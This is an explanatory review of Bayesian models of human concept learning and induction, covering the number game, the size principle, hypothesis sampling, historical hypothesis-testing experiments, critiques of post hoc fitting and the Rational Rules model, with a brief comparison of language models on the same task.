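# Bayesian posterior prediction as a model of human inductive reasoning, and whether people use only a few hypotheses

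## Bayesian prediction and three meanings of "a few hypotheses"

Inductive reasoning is reasoning from particular examples to general conclusions. A child who has heard three or four animals called "horse" then applies the word, mostly correctly, to animals she has never seen. Since the late 1990s the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, later with Noah Goodman and other colleagues, has modelled this ability as a calculation with probabilities. The modelled learner begins with a large set of weighted hypotheses, changes the weights as examples come in, and answers a new question by averaging over the whole set. Two further claims usually accompany the model. The first is that people approximate the average with one hypothesis or a few, because they can hardly run through thousands in their heads. The second is that abstract hypotheses about what sort of rule to expect guide the search for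 specific ones.

Philosophers since David Hume have worked on the logical problem of induction. Tenenbaum, Kemp and Shafto, in *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive reasoning*, also consider a practical problem, which children solve every day, of how to learn a concept from examples that seem far too few. Suppose that a rule accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and a learner knows that it accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64. About 8 × 10²⁸ different sets of numbers contain those four, and logically any of them could be the set the rule accepts. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, gave people these four examples in an experiment on number concepts called the number game, and they overwhelmingly settled on the powers of two.

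### Bayes' rule and the weighted average

The hypothesis space is the set of all rules or concepts a learner could in principle consider. In the number task each hypothesis h is simply a set of numbers. Its prior, P(h), is the weight it has before the learner sees any examples. Its likelihood, P(X | h), is the probability of the observed examples X if h is true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, P(h | X), the weight of the hypothesis once the learner has taken the examples into account:

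P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ [P(X | h′) × P(h′)]

The sum below the line runs over every hypothesis h′ in the space, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

A learner rarely needs the posterior for its own sake. The usual question is whether some new item y belongs to the unknown concept C, and the answer comes from a weighted average, which is what posterior prediction means here:

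P(y in C | X) = Σ [P(y in C | h) × P(h | X)]

For number rules, the first factor is 1 if h contains y and 0 if it does not, so the sum is the total posterior weight of the hypotheses that contain y.

Calculating the likelihood requires an assumption about where the examples come from. Tenenbaum assumes they are drawn at random from the concept, with every member equally likely. A hypothesis with |h| members then gives each example a probability of 1/|h|, and n examples a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ, or zero if any example falls outside the set. This leads to the size principle, which states that smaller hypotheses that fit the examples gain weight over larger ones, and gain more with each further example.

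An example with three hypotheses shows the whole calculation. The candidates are the even numbers (50 members), the multiples of four (25) and the powers of two from 2 to 64 (6), with equal priors. The first example is 16. All three sets contain it, with likelihoods of 1/50, 1/25 and 1/6, a ratio of 3 : 6 : 25. The posteriors are therefore 3/34, 6/34 and 25/34. The number 20 is even and a multiple of four but not a power of two, so it belongs to the concept with probability 9/34, or 0.26. The number 10 is in only the first set, so its probability is 3/34, or 0.09. Further examples change the posteriors as follows.

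| Hypothesis | Members | After 16 | After 16, 8 | After 16, 8, 2 | After 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

The 2 rules out the multiples of four. All four numbers are consistent with the even numbers, but together they favor the powers of two by (50/6)⁴, about 4,800 to 1, because it would be an odd coincidence for four random even numbers all to be powers of two.

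Equal priors were only a convenient assumption. If the learner had thought the powers of two one-tenth as likely as either rival, their posterior after the single example 16 would have been only 0.22, and 20 would have belonged with probability 0.78. After four examples, the same learner would still favour the powers of two over the even numbers by about 480 to 1. The prior therefore matters most when examples are few, but it continues to matter as they accumulate. Tenenbaum mentions the rule "all powers of two except 32 or 4" as logically possible but psychologically implausible. If the rule leaves out both numbers, it has just four members, and after four examples the size principle alone would favour it over the ordinary powers of two by about 5 to 1, so only a low prior prevents the learner from preferring it.

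The assumption of random draws also matters. If a teacher picked numbers without regard to the rule and then reported which ones fit it, smaller sets would gain no extra weight from containing the examples. After 16, all three hypotheses would keep a weight of one third, and after all four examples, the probability that 10 fits the rule would still be one half. People seem to be sensitive to how examples are chosen. Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Kemp (2006), in *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive learning and reasoning*, cite unpublished data on word learning in which the effect of size shrank or vanished when children or adults could see that the examples were not independent random draws.

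### The right answer and the steps that lead to it

This arithmetic is not yet a claim about what goes on in anyone's head. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what counts as a correct solution. The algorithmic level concerns the steps that produce the solution, and the implementation level concerns the brain tissue or hardware that carries them out. Tenenbaum and his co-authors explicitly place their models at the computational level. A model that carries out the Bayesian calculation exactly, with no limit on memory or time, is an ideal learner, a standard to compare people with. A process model describes steps that a mind might take, and it can be wrong even where the ideal learner predicts every answer correctly.

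When a Bayesian sum is too long to compute, statisticians often use Monte Carlo methods, which replace the sum over all possibilities with a limited number of random draws. *Bridging Levels of Analysis for Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2012) proposes this kind of sampling as a link between models of an ideal learner and actual mental processes. Griffiths et al. (2015) call models built on this strategy "rational process models". Given this proposal, a Bayesian can reasonably hold that people consider very few hypotheses, but researchers have meant at least three things by "few".

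### Answering from few, holding few, thinking of few

Hypothesis sampling is the claim that each person answers from one or a few posterior samples. A posterior sample is a single hypothesis drawn at random, with a chance equal to its posterior probability. After seeing the example 16, a person who draws once has a 25/34 chance of getting the powers of two and rejecting both 10 and 20. She has a 6/34 chance of getting the multiples of four and accepting only 20, and a 3/34 chance of getting the even numbers and accepting both. Among a thousand such people, about 265 will accept 20, which matches the probability the ideal learner assigns to 20. People who draw one sample and people who average over all the hypotheses therefore can't be distinguished by their group averages.

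A single person's answers are more informative. Someone who answers both questions from one draw will never accept 10 and reject 20, because every hypothesis in the toy space that contains 10 also contains 20. Someone who makes a fresh draw for each question will give that pair of answers about 6% of the time. Someone who computes the full average and always gives the more probable answer will reject both numbers. The main argument for drawing so few samples is that each extra draw takes time and may not change the answer.

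A different claim is that people keep only a few hypotheses in mind from one example to the next. A learner who has seen 16 might hold only "multiples of four". The 8 fits this rule but the 2 does not, so she must find another rule using whatever she still remembers of the earlier numbers. The ideal learner doesn't have to start again, because it has kept weight on the powers of two all along. Its final posterior is also the same whatever order the four numbers come in, since it is a product of the same factors. A learner who holds one rule at a time can make a mistake in one order that she would avoid in another. Had the 2 come first, she would never have adopted "multiples of four". Experiments that show examples one at a time and record an answer after each are well suited to detecting such effects, because a single judgment at the end of a list provides little evidence of them.

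Another possibility is that people can think of only a few hypotheses at all. Suppose the powers of two do not occur to someone. After seeing 16, she gives the even numbers a probability of one third and the multiples of four two thirds, so she is certain that 20 belongs. After all four examples, only the even numbers remain, so she is certain that 10 belongs, while the ideal learner puts the chance at roughly 1 in 4,800. Neither more samples nor a better memory would help her. The most direct evidence on this possibility comes from studies that ask people to state their hypotheses. Computer models with a small search budget, meaning a cap on how many hypotheses they may generate before answering, show how far a reasoner can get with a short list. Abstract hypotheses can also reduce the number a person has to consider. Tenenbaum's full model of the number task has 5,083 hypotheses, some arithmetical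 and the rest ranges of consecutive numbers. A person who expects an arithmetical rule can ignore the ranges, which are the great majority. Simulations can show whether a learner could acquire such expectations from data, but only experiments can show whether people use them.

These claims are logically independent. A person might be able to think of thousands of rules, consider four of them and base her answer on one. So evidence that she based her answer on one rule isn't evidence of how many she considered, let alone how many she could think of.

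### Hypothesis testing in the 1950s and 1960s

The idea that learners try out one rule or a few predates Tenenbaum's models by some forty years. Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin established the method for studying it in 1956. They laid out cards that differed in attributes such as shape and colour, pointed to one card that fitted a secret concept (such as "red triangle"), and let the learner choose further cards and hear whether each one fitted. *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment* (McGlynn, 1967) describes the two basic strategies. In scanning, the learner tests specific hypotheses, whether one at a time, several at a time or all at once. In focusing, the learner starts from the card that fits and varies its attributes, usually one at a time, to see which of them matter. Bruner and his co-authors thought people turn to focusing partly because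 scanning places demands on memory, whereas focusing does not require them to eliminate hypotheses one after another.

Mathematical psychologists then turned scanning into exact models. In Gordon Bower and Tom Trabasso's version, the learner keeps a hypothesis as long as it gives correct answers. After an error, she draws a new one at random from the full pool, including those she has already rejected. If a proportion c of the pool (weighted by how noticeable each cue is) leads to the solution, she has a probability c of solving the problem after each error, and the average number of errors is 1/c. Frank Restle had compared this sort of learner in 1962 with one who considers several hypotheses at once and one who considers all of them. As Kenoyer (1970) recounts in *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks*, Restle showed that the three versions make the same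 predictions about errors if the learner starts afresh after each mistake, so counting errors could not reveal how many hypotheses people held.

*Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification* (Trabasso and Bower, 1966) tested the assumption that learners start afresh after an error. One group of students sorted cards on which two cues, shape and the position of a dot, each always gave the right answer. For another group, only one of the cues was valid at a time. Whenever a student in that group made a second error, the experimenter called it correct and silently switched to the other cue, with the categories assigned so that the student's answer was now right. A learner with no memory should find the two problems equally easy, because she has the solution if she picks the valid cue, and if she picks the other, her next error makes the experimenter switch to it. The group with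 the switching rule made 6.75 errors on average, counting only those they were told about, while the first group made 4.14. Students evidently remembered that a cue had failed, and so were slow to try it again when it had become the right one. Trabasso and Bower fitted their data with a revised model, in which a learner sets a contradicted cue aside for the next few errors and then forgets that it failed.

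Marvin Levine's experiment of the same year came closer to measuring how many hypotheses people hold. Levine told learners whether they were right only on every fifth trial, and arranged the four trials in between so that the pattern of answers revealed which rule, if any, the person was following. A learner with perfect memory would halve the set of possible rules after each piece of feedback, from eight to four to two to one, while a learner with no memory would not narrow it at all. The estimates fell between the two and, as Kenoyer reports, considerably closer to perfect memory. Learners were also more likely to have the correct rule after three pieces of feedback if more of those had been "right". That is hard to explain if people test one rule at a time, since they would then learn nothing about the other rules from being told "right". Levine concluded that people consider several hypotheses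 at once and base each answer on one of them.

This is good evidence about holding hypotheses in mind, and it goes against the strictest version of the claim that people hold only one. It doesn't show whether people can think of the right hypothesis to begin with, because Trabasso and Bower described all the attributes to their students in advance, and a later experiment by Kenoyer and a colleague gave people a list of the eight possible rules. Early results in Schlag-Rey and Suppes's *Higher-order dimensions in concept identification* suggested that people search by sampling from subsets of hypotheses, and that more general dimensions structure those subsets.

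### The programme of 2006

The older theories did not explain where the hypotheses and their weights come from when the learner isn't given them. Tenenbaum and colleagues made this question central to their research. They add a term, T, to Bayes' rule for the learner's background theory of a domain, so that the prior becomes P(h | T) and the likelihood P(X | h, T). The theory also supplies the hypothesis space. For names of animals, the theory is a family tree of kinds, and the candidate meanings of a new word are the branches of that tree, from basset hounds through dogs to animals. For diseases, it is a food web, along which infection passes from prey to predator. This explains why people think it more likely that grizzly bears have a disease that salmon carry than that salmon have a disease that grizzly bears carry. A measure of similarity between the two animals could not produce this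 difference.

A modeller who can choose a theory for each domain can more easily obtain a good fit. One preliminary experiment in the article partly answers this worry by showing that the models do not fit just any judgments. Participants learned both a family tree and a food web for the same set of species. The model based on the tree correlated strongly with their judgments about genetic properties but not with those about diseases, and the model based on the food web showed the reverse pattern.

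The article adds a level of abstract principles above the particular tree or web. One such principle is that living kinds form a tree at all. A hierarchical Bayesian model learns at both levels from the same data, comparing particular trees with one another and trees in general with other forms, such as a straight line or separate clusters. Tenenbaum and his co-authors ask readers to judge the whole approach by whether it keeps yielding specific models that explain a range of data; they do not regard it as falsifiable in the way a single model is. They acknowledge that they have no account of the mental steps. They list as open questions how tractable algorithms could carry out the inference and how to reconcile it with psychological processes that have sometimes looked dramatically inconsistent with Bayesian principles.

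## Average judgments in the number game

Tenenbaum ran the number game with eight people. He told them that a short computer program accepted some of the numbers up to 100. They saw one or more accepted numbers, chosen at random, and then rated the probability that the program would accept each of 30 test numbers.

The trials fell into three classes. Those with a single example, such as 16 or 60, came first, so that trials with more examples could not bias them. People gave most test numbers fairly similar ratings, slightly higher for numbers that seemed more like the example. After 16, they rated 8 higher than 9 or 6, and 17 higher than 87. After 60, they rated 50 higher than 51, and 63 higher than 43. In the second class, four examples fitted a simple rule. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for all other numbers. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the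 same was true of multiples of ten. The third class used four numbers of similar size that fitted no simple rule, such as 16, 23, 19 and 20. Ratings fell gradually on both sides of the examples, dropping below one half about two or three numbers beyond the largest or smallest example, which is roughly the typical gap between neighbouring examples.

### Rules and similarity from one calculation

Psychologists had often explained gradual answers by similarity to remembered examples and all-or-none answers by abstract rules, with a separate mental system for each. Tenenbaum derived both patterns from a single Bayesian model.

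He based the hypotheses on earlier work with additive clustering, a technique that finds the groups of items that best explain people's similarity judgments. For the digits 0 to 9, it had found groups with a common mathematical property, such as 2, 4 and 8, and runs of consecutive digits, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Clustering all hundred numbers was impractical, so he wrote down two families of hypotheses by analogy. The mathematical family contains the odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, the multiples and powers of small numbers, and the numbers that end in the same digit. The other family contains every interval of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. There are 33 mathematical sets and 5,050 intervals, including those with only one member, for a total of 5,083 hypotheses.

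The prior treats the families as groups. A fraction λ of the total weight goes to the mathematical sets, which divide it equally, and the remaining 1 − λ goes to the intervals. An interval with |h| members gets a share proportional to

(|h| / σ²) × e^(−|h|/σ)

This quantity is largest when |h| equals σ, so intervals of medium length get the most weight. Tenenbaum treated λ and σ as free parameters and used λ = 1/2 and σ = 10. Each mathematical set then starts with a weight of 1/66, about 150 times that of the average interval. The remaining calculation is the same as in the previous section, using all 5,083 sets.

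After the single example 16, the weight is widely spread. With these settings, all the intervals together hold about 28% of it, and no mathematical set holds more than 29%. The average is about 0.35 for 8, 0.25 for 17, 0.19 for 9, 0.16 for 6 and almost nothing for 87, which agrees with the preferences people showed. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the powers of two hold nearly all the weight, as they did in the example with three hypotheses, so the average for any number is close to 0 or close to 1.

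After 16, 23, 19 and 20, no hypothesis is far more probable than all the others. No mathematical set contains all four numbers, and the most probable intervals (16 to 23, 15 to 23, 15 to 24 and so on) are similar in size. Averaging over these intervals gives a probability of about 0.72 for 24, 0.53 for 25 and 0.39 for 26, so it falls below one half between 25 and 26, as people's ratings did. Certainty therefore depends on how much the hypotheses differ in size as well as on the number of examples. In a related task, where the concepts were rectangles in a space of continuous features, Tenenbaum found that learners needed around 50 examples to converge on the smallest rectangle.

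He compared the full model with two simpler versions. One drops the size principle, so a hypothesis either fits the examples or doesn't, and averages over those that fit. It predicts well after one example, but its predictions do not become all-or-none after 16, 8, 2 and 64. The other keeps the size principle but uses only the smallest set that fits, instead of averaging. It predicts well after 16, 8, 2 and 64, but after 16 alone the smallest set is the interval containing only 16, so it gives every other number a probability of zero. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.91), the version without the size principle for 74%, and the version without averaging for 47%.

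The exact figures depend on the mix of trials, since more trials with clear rules would have made the version without averaging look better. The qualitative result is more reliable, because each simplified version fails on a kind of trial that the other, or the full model, handles well.

### Learning a word from one example or three

Tenenbaum found the same pattern with words. People learning an imaginary language saw one or three photographs labeled "blicket" and picked out the other blickets from 24 objects. A single example might be a dalmatian, and a set of three might be three dalmatians, three dogs of various breeds or three different animals. After one example, people were more likely to choose objects the more similar they were to it, and after three they mostly chose objects in the narrowest category that covered the examples. The full model reached an R² of 0.98, against 0.83 without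 the size principle and 0.76 without averaging. Tenenbaum built the model's hypotheses by clustering people's similarity judgments, and added a preference for everyday categories such as "dog".

Xu and Tenenbaum developed this into a theory of how adults and children learn names for kinds of object in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007). Their central problem is that a child who hears "dog" while a dalmatian called Max runs past can't tell whether the word means dalmatians, dogs, animals or just Max. Yet children learn such words from a few examples, without being told what the words don't cover.

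Two older accounts of how children learn words have trouble with this. In the first, children eliminate meanings until one remains. They might assume from the start that a noun names a whole object and a natural kind, which rules out "the front half of a dog" and "all spotted things". But dalmatians, dogs and animals all fit that assumption, and seeing more dalmatians cannot eliminate any of them. A built-in preference for everyday categories would lead children to choose "dog", but it would make "dalmatian" or "animal" harder to learn. In the second account, children gradually come to associate words with things. Many models of this type treat an example of one word as evidence against every other word, even though Max is a dalmatian, a dog and an animal.

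The size principle explains how examples that fit two meanings of a word can still favor the narrower one. If one dog in ten were a dalmatian, three dogs picked at random would all be dalmatians only once in a thousand times, so three dalmatians in a row are strong evidence that the word means "dalmatian" rather than "dog". Xu and Tenenbaum tested the theory in three experiments with adults and children, and found that it fitted the answers better than the rival accounts and explained the main qualitative patterns.

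### A test on 255 sets

Eight people and a few well-chosen sets provide limited evidence. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) published a much larger collection of number-game answers, which researchers have since used to test the model. They drew 255 sets of one to four examples from 79 concepts, ranging from the even numbers to unusual ones such as 2ⁿ + 1. People answered yes or no instead of giving a rating, and the test numbers included every number from 1 to 100. The collection has 272,700 answers, or ten to eleven for each combination of set and test number.

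The standard model does noticeably worse here. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) found that its predictions for 51 of the sets correlated at 0.66 with the proportion of people who said yes (an R² of about 0.44). Its root-mean-square error was 0.30. Because each question had so few answers, chance variation alone would produce an error of at most about 0.15, so most of the model's error is not due to chance.

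Lake and colleagues wanted to know what Tenenbaum's model was missing. They trained a neural network on 100,000 artificial tasks generated from the model, until the two made almost identical predictions, and then trained it further on people's answers to 178 of the other sets. On the 51 test sets, this hybrid had a correlation of 0.81 and an error of 0.15. A network trained only on the human answers had a correlation of just 0.54, so starting from the Bayesian model improved the predictions.

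Fitting a separate prior for each hypothesis to the training answers, more than 5,000 numbers in all, raised the Bayesian model's correlation on the test sets only from 0.66 to 0.67. Also letting each hypothesis make some of its members more likely examples than others raised the correlation to 0.78. This suggests that the main fault lies outside the prior weights, probably in the assumption that a concept is a sharply bounded set whose members are all equally likely to appear as examples.

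In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) repeated Tenenbaum's comparison of the full and cut-down models on the 255 sets. They measured the distance between predictions and answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Version of the model | Numbers, eight people (R², higher is better) | Words (R², higher is better) | 255 number sets (distance, lower is better) |
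|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| No size principle | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Smallest fitting hypothesis only | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Averaging matters as much as before, but removing the size principle now improves the fit slightly. The comparison is slightly unfair to the full model. Its distance fell to 0.30 when Bazigaran and Sohn raised the share of prior weight on mathematical sets from 0.5 to 0.9, while the cut-down versions kept fixed settings. Even so, the larger dataset supports averaging much more clearly than it supports the size principle at full strength.

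### Language models on the same task

Bazigaran and Sohn also gave the 255 sets to o1-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and asked each question ten times. Its answers were less like the Bayesian model's than people's were. After one example, it mostly accepted only that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers related by a rule. This difference largely disappeared with four examples. The version of the Bayesian model that uses only the smallest fitting hypothesis matched o1-mini's answers best, with a distance of 0.42, but matched people's answers worst. Three other language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, gave less systematic answers.

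These models are now old, and the results are weak evidence about current ones. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared people with 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026, using 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning, including concept learning. Larger and newer models came closer to people's average answers, but the best reached an R² of only 0.59 on text-based experiments, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Repeated runs of one model gave nearly the same answer. Ten runs of o1-mini are therefore a poor substitute for ten people, and part of the difference that Bazigaran and Sohn measured may come from comparing what is effectively one respondent with a group.

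### Where the standard model goes wrong

Where the standard model errs on particular sets, people seem to prefer simple, familiar properties to narrower ones that the size principle favours. After 66 and 78, the model gives "multiples of six" a posterior of 0.53 and the even numbers only 0.05. People largely overlooked the multiples of six or found them less compelling. Lake and colleagues' hybrid predicts people's answers better, and it behaves as if the even numbers had a weight of 0.46. After 8, 80 and 48, the standard model puts 0.89 on the multiples of eight, but people also accepted other even numbers and numbers ending in 8. They also accepted all the numbers in the eighties, which even the hybrid failed to predict.

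An automated search for better theories reached a similar conclusion. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents write theories as computer programs, look for answers that the current best theory fails to predict, and propose revisions. The system started with Tenenbaum's model and two variants by Bigelow and Piantadosi, one with extra rules such as "contains the digit 7" and one with a fitted prior for each rule. In each round, it chose 280 questions, each pairing a set of examples with a test number, and received nine human answers to each.

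The winning theory beat all three starting models on questions that the system had never seen. It is still a Bayesian learner, but it treats each example as weaker evidence than an ideal learner would, and it gives more prior weight to some concepts, such as "numbers above 50". After a single example, people are more willing to accept its factors (such as 12 after seeing 60) than the best starting model predicts, and the winning theory comes closer to their judgments. A rival theory that the system named "three-example memory + doubt" did almost as well on the unseen questions and better on those the system had used, so even a dataset this large does not clearly separate two theories with different mechanisms.

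### How much an example counts

Why would people treat examples as weak evidence? One possibility is that they doubt that the examples are independent random draws from the concept. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, turned this doubt into a model. A learner believes that each example is a random draw from the concept with probability θ, and that otherwise it was selected without regard to the concept. For numbers from 1 to 100, the likelihood of an example that fits h becomes

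P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/100 + θ/|h|

With θ = 1 this is the ordinary size principle, and with θ = 0 size has no effect.

Navarro and colleagues tested 22 students on problems such as the range of temperatures in which a bacterium can survive. The students saw a few temperatures at which it had survived, estimated the chance of survival at 24 others, and repeated the estimates after two further batches of examples. Learners who apply the size principle should become more doubtful about temperatures outside the observed range as examples accumulate within it. The students' estimates for those temperatures did fall, but by only 2.3 percentage points on average. In a second experiment with 20 people, the fall was 3.0 points. Navarro and colleagues also fitted θ, the degree to which someone applies the size principle, to each person separately and found large differences. Some people ignored size,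 a few applied the principle in full, and most fell in between, usually towards the lower end.

The second experiment also varied the story participants were told about where the examples came from. In one version a helpful local guide offered the participant tasty fruit, and in the other the participant had gathered fruit more or less at random. The story made no detectable difference to θ, which is surprising because the way examples were chosen did matter in the unpublished word-learning data mentioned earlier. Navarro and colleagues suspect that their stories were too subtle. Tenenbaum had told his participants outright that the examples were random, which may be one reason the size principle worked so well for him.

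A moderate θ would explain much of the mixed record in the number game. With θ = 0.2, the advantage that the size principle gives the multiples of six over the even numbers after the examples 66 and 78 falls from about 10:1 to about 3:1, so a modest preference for the even numbers is enough to reverse it. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the advantage of the powers of two over the even numbers falls from about 4,800:1 to about 140:1, which still produces all-or-none answers, so the results of Tenenbaum's second class of trials would look much the same under a strong size principle as under a weak one.

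### The charge of fitting after the fact

The freedom to choose θ adds to an older criticism of Bayesian models. Marcus and Davis (2013) argued in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* that "post hoc practices" undermine the Bayesian programme, and that a probabilistic model is not necessarily rational or optimal. They recalculated several published models in their *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"*. They either kept a model's structure and took its priors from more accurate or more relevant data, or applied the unchanged model to a closely related task.

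The same complaint applies to the number game. Tenenbaum decided which 33 mathematical sets to include and fitted λ and σ to the data. Bigelow and Piantadosi added rules and replaced the prior over intervals, and Bazigaran and Sohn's best value of λ was 0.9, where Tenenbaum had used 0.5. A prior can also have the same effect on answers as a sampling assumption. Navarro and colleagues show that, after one set of examples, a learner who expects narrow ranges and ignores size can give the same answers as a learner who expects nothing in particular and applies the size principle. Only the way their answers change with a larger set of examples distinguishes the two learners, so a good fit to answers after one set doesn't establish either the prior or the sampling assumption.

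Some of this freedom is avoidable. In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum obtained their hypotheses about ten mammals by clustering similarity judgments from a separate group of people, and allowed combinations of up to three clusters. They then asked 24 people how likely horses were to get a disease, given examples of other animals with it. The model fitted these judgments moderately better than one based on similarity alone. It also predicted, as the similarity model cannot, that the disease would seem less likely in horses after three examples of chimps with it than after one, because three are stronger evidence that only chimps get it. People's judgments showed this effect for all five animals tested, though it was small.

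Goodman and several colleagues replied to Marcus and Davis in 2015, defending the models as relevant and robust and arguing that the approach does not depend on people being optimal. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) had already answered a similar charge, that Bayesians tell "just so" stories about the mind. They objected that the critics had misdescribed the aims of Bayesian modelling and had not compared it with any specific alternative. In 2017, Sean Tauber and colleagues proposed setting optimality aside and estimating people's assumptions from the data. Under this approach, a good fit describes people's assumptions without showing that they are correct.

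The replies are a better defense of the framework than of any particular choice of prior. For the number game, the best answer to the charge is the test on new sets. If the model had succeeded because its priors were flexible, fitting thousands of priors should have made it match Bigelow and Piantadosi's data, but it did not. The model can therefore fail, and it apparently gets the exact strength of the size principle wrong.

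### What an average can conceal

Nearly all the comparisons in the number game use answers averaged across people. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that averages can badly misrepresent individuals. For example, if each of the eight people in Tenenbaum's third class of trials had settled on a single interval, with its edges in a different place, their average could still have been a smooth gradient. Tenenbaum reports that all eight showed roughly the same gradient, which counts against this possibility for those trials, but his measures of fit use only the averages.

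For the same reason, the fact that the version without averaging fails does not show that each person averages over many hypotheses. That version assumes everyone answers from the same hypothesis, the smallest one that fits. Under hypothesis sampling, people can answer from different hypotheses, and their pooled answers would match the full model's.

In the example with three hypotheses, the ideal learner gave 20 a probability of 0.26 after seeing 16. An average rating near 0.26 could come from eight people who are all unsure, or from two who are certain that 20 belongs and six who are certain that it doesn't. Yes-or-no answers don't separate these cases either, because someone who is unsure must still choose one.

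## Average judgments about categories defined by rules

Tenenbaum's model of the number game was limited to a fixed list of roughly 5,000 hypotheses. But people can combine properties they already know into new concepts, such as "large, and either red or round", and no fixed list could hold every combination. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues replaced the list with a grammar, a short set of instructions for building rules. In their Rational Rules model, the grammar also determines the prior, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a weight for each rule.

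### Building a rule and calculating its prior

In the model, each object has features that take the value 0 or 1, which might stand for small and large. A rule consists of one or more lists of conditions, and an object belongs to the concept if it meets every condition on at least one list. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form. A long enough rule of this kind can express any division of the objects into members and non-members.

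A learner builds a rule through a series of choices. To build "feature 1 is 0", or f1 = 0, she opens a sense, adds a condition, picks feature 1, picks the value 0, and then adds no further condition and no further sense. The prior of the rule is the product of the probabilities of these choices. Goodman and colleagues saw no reason to fix the chance p of adding one more sense, so they averaged over every value of p from 0 to 1. Adding one sense and then stopping has probability p(1 − p), which averages 1/6. The same reasoning gives 1/6 for adding one condition and stopping. With four features to choose from, and two values for each, the prior is

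P(f1 = 0) = 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/288 ≈ 0.0035

(The article prints 0.0017, half the product of these factors, apparently by mistake.)

Longer rules require more choices and so have lower priors. The rule "(f1 = 0 and f3 = 0) or (f2 = 0 and f4 = 0)" has a prior of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 1/59,000 of the prior of f1 = 0. Repeating a feature lowers the prior less than adding a new one, so replacing f2 with f1 in the longer rule raises its prior to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. This is because the model treats each feature's probability of appearing in a rule as unknown, and one appearance is evidence that this probability is high.

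### Rules with exceptions

A strict learner would reject f1 = 0 after a single counterexample. Goodman and colleagues instead allow for outliers, examples that the learner should ignore because the rule does not explain them. If a rule F misclassifies Q of the examples, the likelihood of their labels is

P(labels | F) ∝ e^(−bQ)

Here e^(−b) is the probability that any one example is an outlier. This probability is about 37% at b = 1 and 0.25% at b = 6. Each mistake therefore divides a rule's posterior by e^b. Showing the whole set of examples N times is equivalent to multiplying b by N, so a modeller can roughly represent practice by raising b.

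This likelihood has no size principle, unlike Tenenbaum's likelihood for numbers. The learner sees labelled members and non-members, and a shorter conference version of the article (Goodman, Griffiths and colleagues, 2007) assumes that the choice of objects does not depend on the concept. When two rules fit the examples equally well, only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

### The 5-4 problem

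Medin and Schaffer introduced the best-known test of such models in 1978. Learners see five items from category A and four from category B, each with four two-valued features, and practise until they can sort them accurately. They then classify these nine items and the seven remaining combinations of features. Goodman and colleagues used data from a 1994 replication by Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley.

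No single feature sorts all nine items correctly. The rules f1 = 0 and f3 = 0 each misclassify two items, f4 = 0 misclassifies three, and f2 = 0 misclassifies four. All four rules have the same prior, so at b = 1 each extra mistake divides the posterior by 2.7. The posteriors are 0.234 for each of the first two rules, 0.086 for the third and 0.031 for the fourth. For each item, the table gives the total weight of the rules above that put it in A, the proportion of A answers the full model predicts, and the proportion people gave.

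| Item | Category in training | Weight of the single-feature rules that accept it | Full model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 0101 | A | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 0100 | A | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0010 | A | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 1000 | A | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0011 | B | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 1001 | B | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1110 | B | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
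| 1111 | B | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0000 | not shown | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The full model also counts the longer rules, and it assumes that half the learners look for a rule for A and half for a rule for B, but the four short rules explain most of the pattern. All four accept 0000, so the model gives this item a higher probability than any item it was trained on. People had never seen 0000, but they accepted it about as often as the best-learned member of A. Psychologists had often explained this result by saying that people store a prototype, or typical member, of each category, but the Rational Rules model predicts high acceptance of 0000 without using prototypes.

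The longer rule from the earlier example sorts all nine items correctly. At b = 1, avoiding two mistakes multiplies its likelihood by only 7.4, which is too little to make up for a prior 59,000 times lower. At b = 6, avoiding them multiplies its likelihood by about 163,000. The longer rule then has the highest posterior, 0.059, compared with 0.027 for each of the two best short rules.

### A tie between rules and remembered examples

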